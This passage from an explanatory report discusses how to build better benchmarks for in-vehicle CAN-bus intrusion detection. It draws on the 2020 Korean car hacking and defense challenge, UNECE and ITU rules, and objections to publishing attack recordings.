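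Sources disagree on whether criminals attack cars over the CAN bus. Lampe and Meng wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had carried out an automotive attack in the wild. But Koltai and colleagues cite a news report from April 2023 about thieves who steal cars by injecting CAN messages. Recordings of such thefts would be a valuable check on researchers' assumptions. They rank low in the table only because they would cover a narrow range of attacks. Thieves want to unlock and start a parked car, so the recordings would reveal little about attacks that inject false speeds on a motorway.

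Solaas and colleagues describe a scale of driving automation that runs from level 0, where the driver gets no assistance, to level 5, where the car needs no driver. Rajapaksha's team switched off the automated functions of its car, so the attacks in CAN-MIRGU took place at roughly level 0.

More recent recordings don't necessarily close these gaps. HCRL's *M-CAN intrusion dataset* comes from a drive around Korea University in 2022, but it has only about 36 minutes of normal traffic, and its attacks are floods and random messages.

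### What a better benchmark would need

Lampe and Meng list seven shortcomings of public CAN data: too little normal traffic, too few attack types, too few vehicles, low realism, overly harmless attacks, outdated cars, and missing labels. Better recordings would fix all seven, but a benchmark also needs rules for using the recordings. Most problems with published scores come from the lack of such rules.

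Benchmark makers should document how they produced each anomaly. They should report the attack rate measured in the recording, which can differ from the planned rate, and whether anyone saw the vehicle react. They should also label every false message individually and mark missing messages and faults by their start and end times.

The split should keep whole drives together and reserve some vehicles and some types of attack for testing. Its documentation should also give the frequency of attacks in each part. In can-train-and-test, the number of normal frames per attack frame ranges from 36 to 927, according to *Multi-Stage Knowledge-Distilled VGAE and GAT for Robust Controller-Area-Network Intrusion Detection*. A difference that large can change a detector's F1 score by itself.

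Some test labels should stay secret, so nobody can tune a detector to them. The organisers would then calculate the scores themselves, which would also prevent groups from using different definitions of F1.

A benchmark needs version numbers if its maintainers correct it or add new attacks. The Eindhoven recordings are a good model. Dupont and colleagues put them in a public research archive on 30 October 2019 and added a second version 15 days later. The archive lists both versions with their dates, so a paper can state exactly which one it used. When researchers discover a new type of attack, the maintainers could add it in the next version and report detection scores for it separately, so that older results remain comparable on the older attacks.

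A benchmark should come with a reference detector. Koltai and colleagues point out that the field still has no standard detector to compare new proposals with. A few simple rules would be enough, and a contest in South Korea has shown that such rules can be strong detectors.

### The 2020 Attack and Defense Challenge

HCRL's dataset of attacks on a Hyundai Avante comes from a contest that ran from September to November 2020. The laboratory organised it with the Korea Internet & Security Agency and the company Culture Makers. Kang, Kwak and colleagues (2021) explain in *Car Hacking and Defense Competition on In-Vehicle Network* that teams had to both attack the car and detect each other's attacks. The contest therefore tested detectors on attacks that their developers had not seen.

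In the preliminary round, each team received 3.7 million labelled messages for training and a test set of 3.8 million unlabelled messages to classify as normal or attack. A public leaderboard displayed the scores. Both sets contained floods, random messages, replays and spoofing, but the spoofing attacks differed. The training set had a false warning and a false engine speed, while the test set had false engine-off and collision warnings and a rear camera screen that suddenly switched on. The test attacks also used different IDs, so a detector couldn't succeed by memorising the ones from training.

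(Lampe and Meng describe the car as generally stationary during the attacks. But slightly more than half of the attack messages in the preliminary round come from recordings of a moving car.)

The score was an F1 over all messages, so it gave little weight to the new spoofing attacks. Floods make up 49% of the attack messages in the test set and spoofing only 11%. A detector that missed every spoofed message but made no other mistake would still have an F1 of 0.94. Separate scores for each type of attack would have revealed that failure.

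Twenty-five teams registered, 19 submitted results and seven reached the final. In the final, each team had ten minutes to carry out up to five attacks of its own on the car. The organisers banned random messages and required each attack to have an effect that staff could see. For safety, a lift kept the car off the ground. The detection programs ran on cloud servers that the teams couldn't access that day, and had 20 minutes to classify each session.

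The organisers labelled the messages automatically. The attacking computer sent every false message to the car and a copy to a separate bus that carried nothing else. A program then compared the two recordings and labelled the matching messages in the car's traffic as attacks. This works only for messages that the attacker adds, because if an attacker had silenced an ECU, the separate bus would not have recorded the missing messages.

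Detection counted for 50% of the final mark, attacks for 30% and a presentation for 20%. An attack earned more points if it was dangerous or if the other teams' detectors missed it.

| Team | Average F1 in the final | Average time per session | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.869 | 33 s | Rules |
| B | 0.864 | 155 s | Decision-tree models and rules |
| C | 0.816 | 355 s | Decision-tree model and lists of allowed and forbidden values |
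| D | 0.812 | 257 s | Decision-tree model |
| E | 0.675 | 295 s | Rules and a decision-tree model |
| F | 0.445 | 147 s | Decision-tree models |
| G | 0 | 114 s | Clustering |

Team A won the detection part without any machine learning. Its program looked for unused IDs and message lengths, then for wrong constants, counters or checksums in the data, and then for messages that arrived at the wrong time. The team had worked out what each byte of each message normally does, which takes a lot of effort but produces a very fast program. Five of the 19 teams in the preliminary round used deep learning, but no team did in the final, partly because of the time limit.

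The best F1 score fell by 0.13 between the two rounds, to 0.869, so it must have been almost perfect in the first. Kang and colleagues attribute the drop to the unknown attacks and to more varied normal traffic, since the attacking teams could also turn the steering wheel or open doors. Even 0.869 may overstate the best detector's performance, because each team's average included its own session, in which its detector faced attacks the team had designed.

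Team C had the best attacks. It looked for the smallest number of messages that would still control the car and needed only 2,000, while the other teams sent between 6,000 and 160,000. Its attacks scored very well for detection difficulty. The scoring gave teams a reason to use so few messages, which the organisers of a fixed dataset might not have thought to do.

The public download leaves out the most interesting part of the contest, the seven teams' attacks. According to *Car Hacking* (Kang, Kwak and colleagues, 2021), the dataset's official page, the download contains the preliminary round and only the organisers' own attack session from the final. The page also lists attack labels in every file, so the test labels are public and nobody can repeat the blind test. On request, the organisers also gave teams recordings of normal driving with video of the driver and the road ahead. The published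 files have no video, which would have been a start on combining network and sensor data.

### What manufacturers must do, and for whom

Manufacturers have the cars, the decoding rules and the test tracks, and regulation already requires them to look for attacks. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets cybersecurity conditions for type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model in the countries that apply the regulation. Under paragraph 7.3.7, a manufacturer must take measures to detect and prevent attacks on its vehicles, support its own monitoring, and make it possible to analyse attempted or successful attacks afterwards. The monitoring must be continual, include vehicles already on the road, and be able to find attacks in vehicle data and logs while respecting the privacy of owners and drivers.

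If criminals are attacking cars over the CAN bus, these logs are the most likely place to find a recording. A manufacturer must report the results of its monitoring, including relevant information on new attacks, to the approval authority at least once a year, but this information doesn't go to researchers. Authorities share their approvals and test criteria with one another through a secure database, and they must keep a manufacturer's protected know-how confidential.

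The regulation's provisions on detection, testing and reporting don't require anyone to publish test data, and they don't set a minimum detection rate or a limit on false alarms. A manufacturer has to carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" before approval, and the authority checks a sample of the security measures on a real vehicle. One annex could still help benchmark makers because it lists threats that manufacturers must consider. These include malicious CAN, V2X and diagnostic messages, flooding of the CAN bus, and a single attacker who pretends to be many vehicles.

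The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, encourages more sharing through its *Guidelines for sharing security threat information on connected vehicles* (2023), which give organisations principles and procedures for exchanging anything that helps them identify, assess, monitor or respond to threats. The table of contents lists chapters on the organisations' roles, sharing rules and how to set up a sharing community, but none on test datasets. An appendix presents the practice of Auto-ISAC, the car industry's organisation for exchanging such information. The guidelines are an ITU recommendation and therefore voluntary, so they don't oblige anyone to publish data.

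A newer ITU recommendation, *Evaluation methodology for in-vehicle intrusion detection systems*, comes closer to what a benchmark needs. Approved on 29 August 2026, it describes how to evaluate detectors' performance and effectiveness. It would give researchers who adopted it a common procedure, but its official summary doesn't mention a common dataset.

### Who could run it

No single type of organisation seems able to do everything a better benchmark requires. Manufacturers could easily supply data from normal driving, but they also lack attack data. At Scania, Sundfeldt and colleagues had to generate attack data from normal traffic because real attack data was scarce. A manufacturer would also have a conflict of interest if it ran a test of its own detectors.

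Universities have made most of the attack datasets and know how to test them, but they struggle to maintain them. When a research project ends, the people who know the data leave and nobody corrects the labels. Companies have the same problem. For example, ETAS archived Bosch's SynCAN four years after its release.

Governments have paid for related work. In Japan, a national research programme on automated driving commissioned a study of the methods, procedures and environments needed to evaluate in-vehicle detectors, partly to produce an evaluation guideline. PwC Consulting summarised the study in *Research of New Cyberattack Techniques and Countermeasure Technologies* (2023). In the United States, Oak Ridge National Laboratory has published data on both attacks and faults, and it has a dynamometer.

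The most promising option is probably to make the arrangement behind the 2020 challenge permanent. A public agency would pay for it and guarantee that the data stays available, a university or national laboratory would run the tests, and manufacturers would lend cars and supply long recordings of normal driving. South Korea already has the people for this. Its government, Hyundai and a national research institute support a revision of another recommendation, ITU's *Guidelines for an intrusion detection system for in-vehicle networks* (2025). The revision will also cover threats to CAN FD and automotive Ethernet, and one of its editors, Huy Kang Kim, helped run the 2020 challenge. However, it isn't due until September 2028 and won't by itself provide recordings of these newer networks.

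### Objections to a public, fixed test

Publishing recordings of attacks could help attackers. All cars of one model use the same messages, so a recording that reveals how to interfere with the steering would be useful against all of them. This is a good reason to withhold some recordings, as the Oak Ridge group did with the traffic that triggered an accelerator vulnerability. It is a much weaker reason to withhold recordings of ordinary attacks that send false speeds or flood the network, because an attacker with access to the car could produce those without the dataset.

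Manufacturers may also fear lawsuits or bad publicity if a dataset reveals a weakness in their cars. Disguising the car helps, but it removes information that some detectors need. A better solution is to bring the detector to the data, as in the final of the 2020 challenge. A manufacturer could keep its recordings on a closed server, run the programs that researchers submit, and return only the scores. Outsiders could not check the labels, however, so errors like those in OTIDS might go unnoticed for years. An independent laboratory would have to inspect the data, and the maintainers could publish each test set once a new one replaced it.

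A group can also raise its best score on a fixed test by chance if it submits many versions of its detector. Suppose it submits 20 versions to a test with 50 attacks, and each version has a true detection rate of 80%. If the versions make independent errors, the best of them will catch about 45 of the 50 attacks, or 90%. Keeping the labels secret doesn't prevent this if the group sees its score after every attempt. The maintainers can limit the number of submissions, use many more attacks, and calculate the final ranking on data that wasn't used for earlier scores.

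A fixed recording can't represent an attacker who studies a detector and changes the attack to avoid it, so even a perfect score doesn't prove that a car is secure.

Regular new rounds would give researchers less reason to tune their detectors to old attacks, but they take a lot of work to run. The 2020 final took two days, and the staff had to clear error codes and disconnect the car's battery for more than ten minutes between sessions because the attacks left false warnings. A new round every year or two, with the old recordings available for quick comparisons, would be more realistic than a permanent contest.
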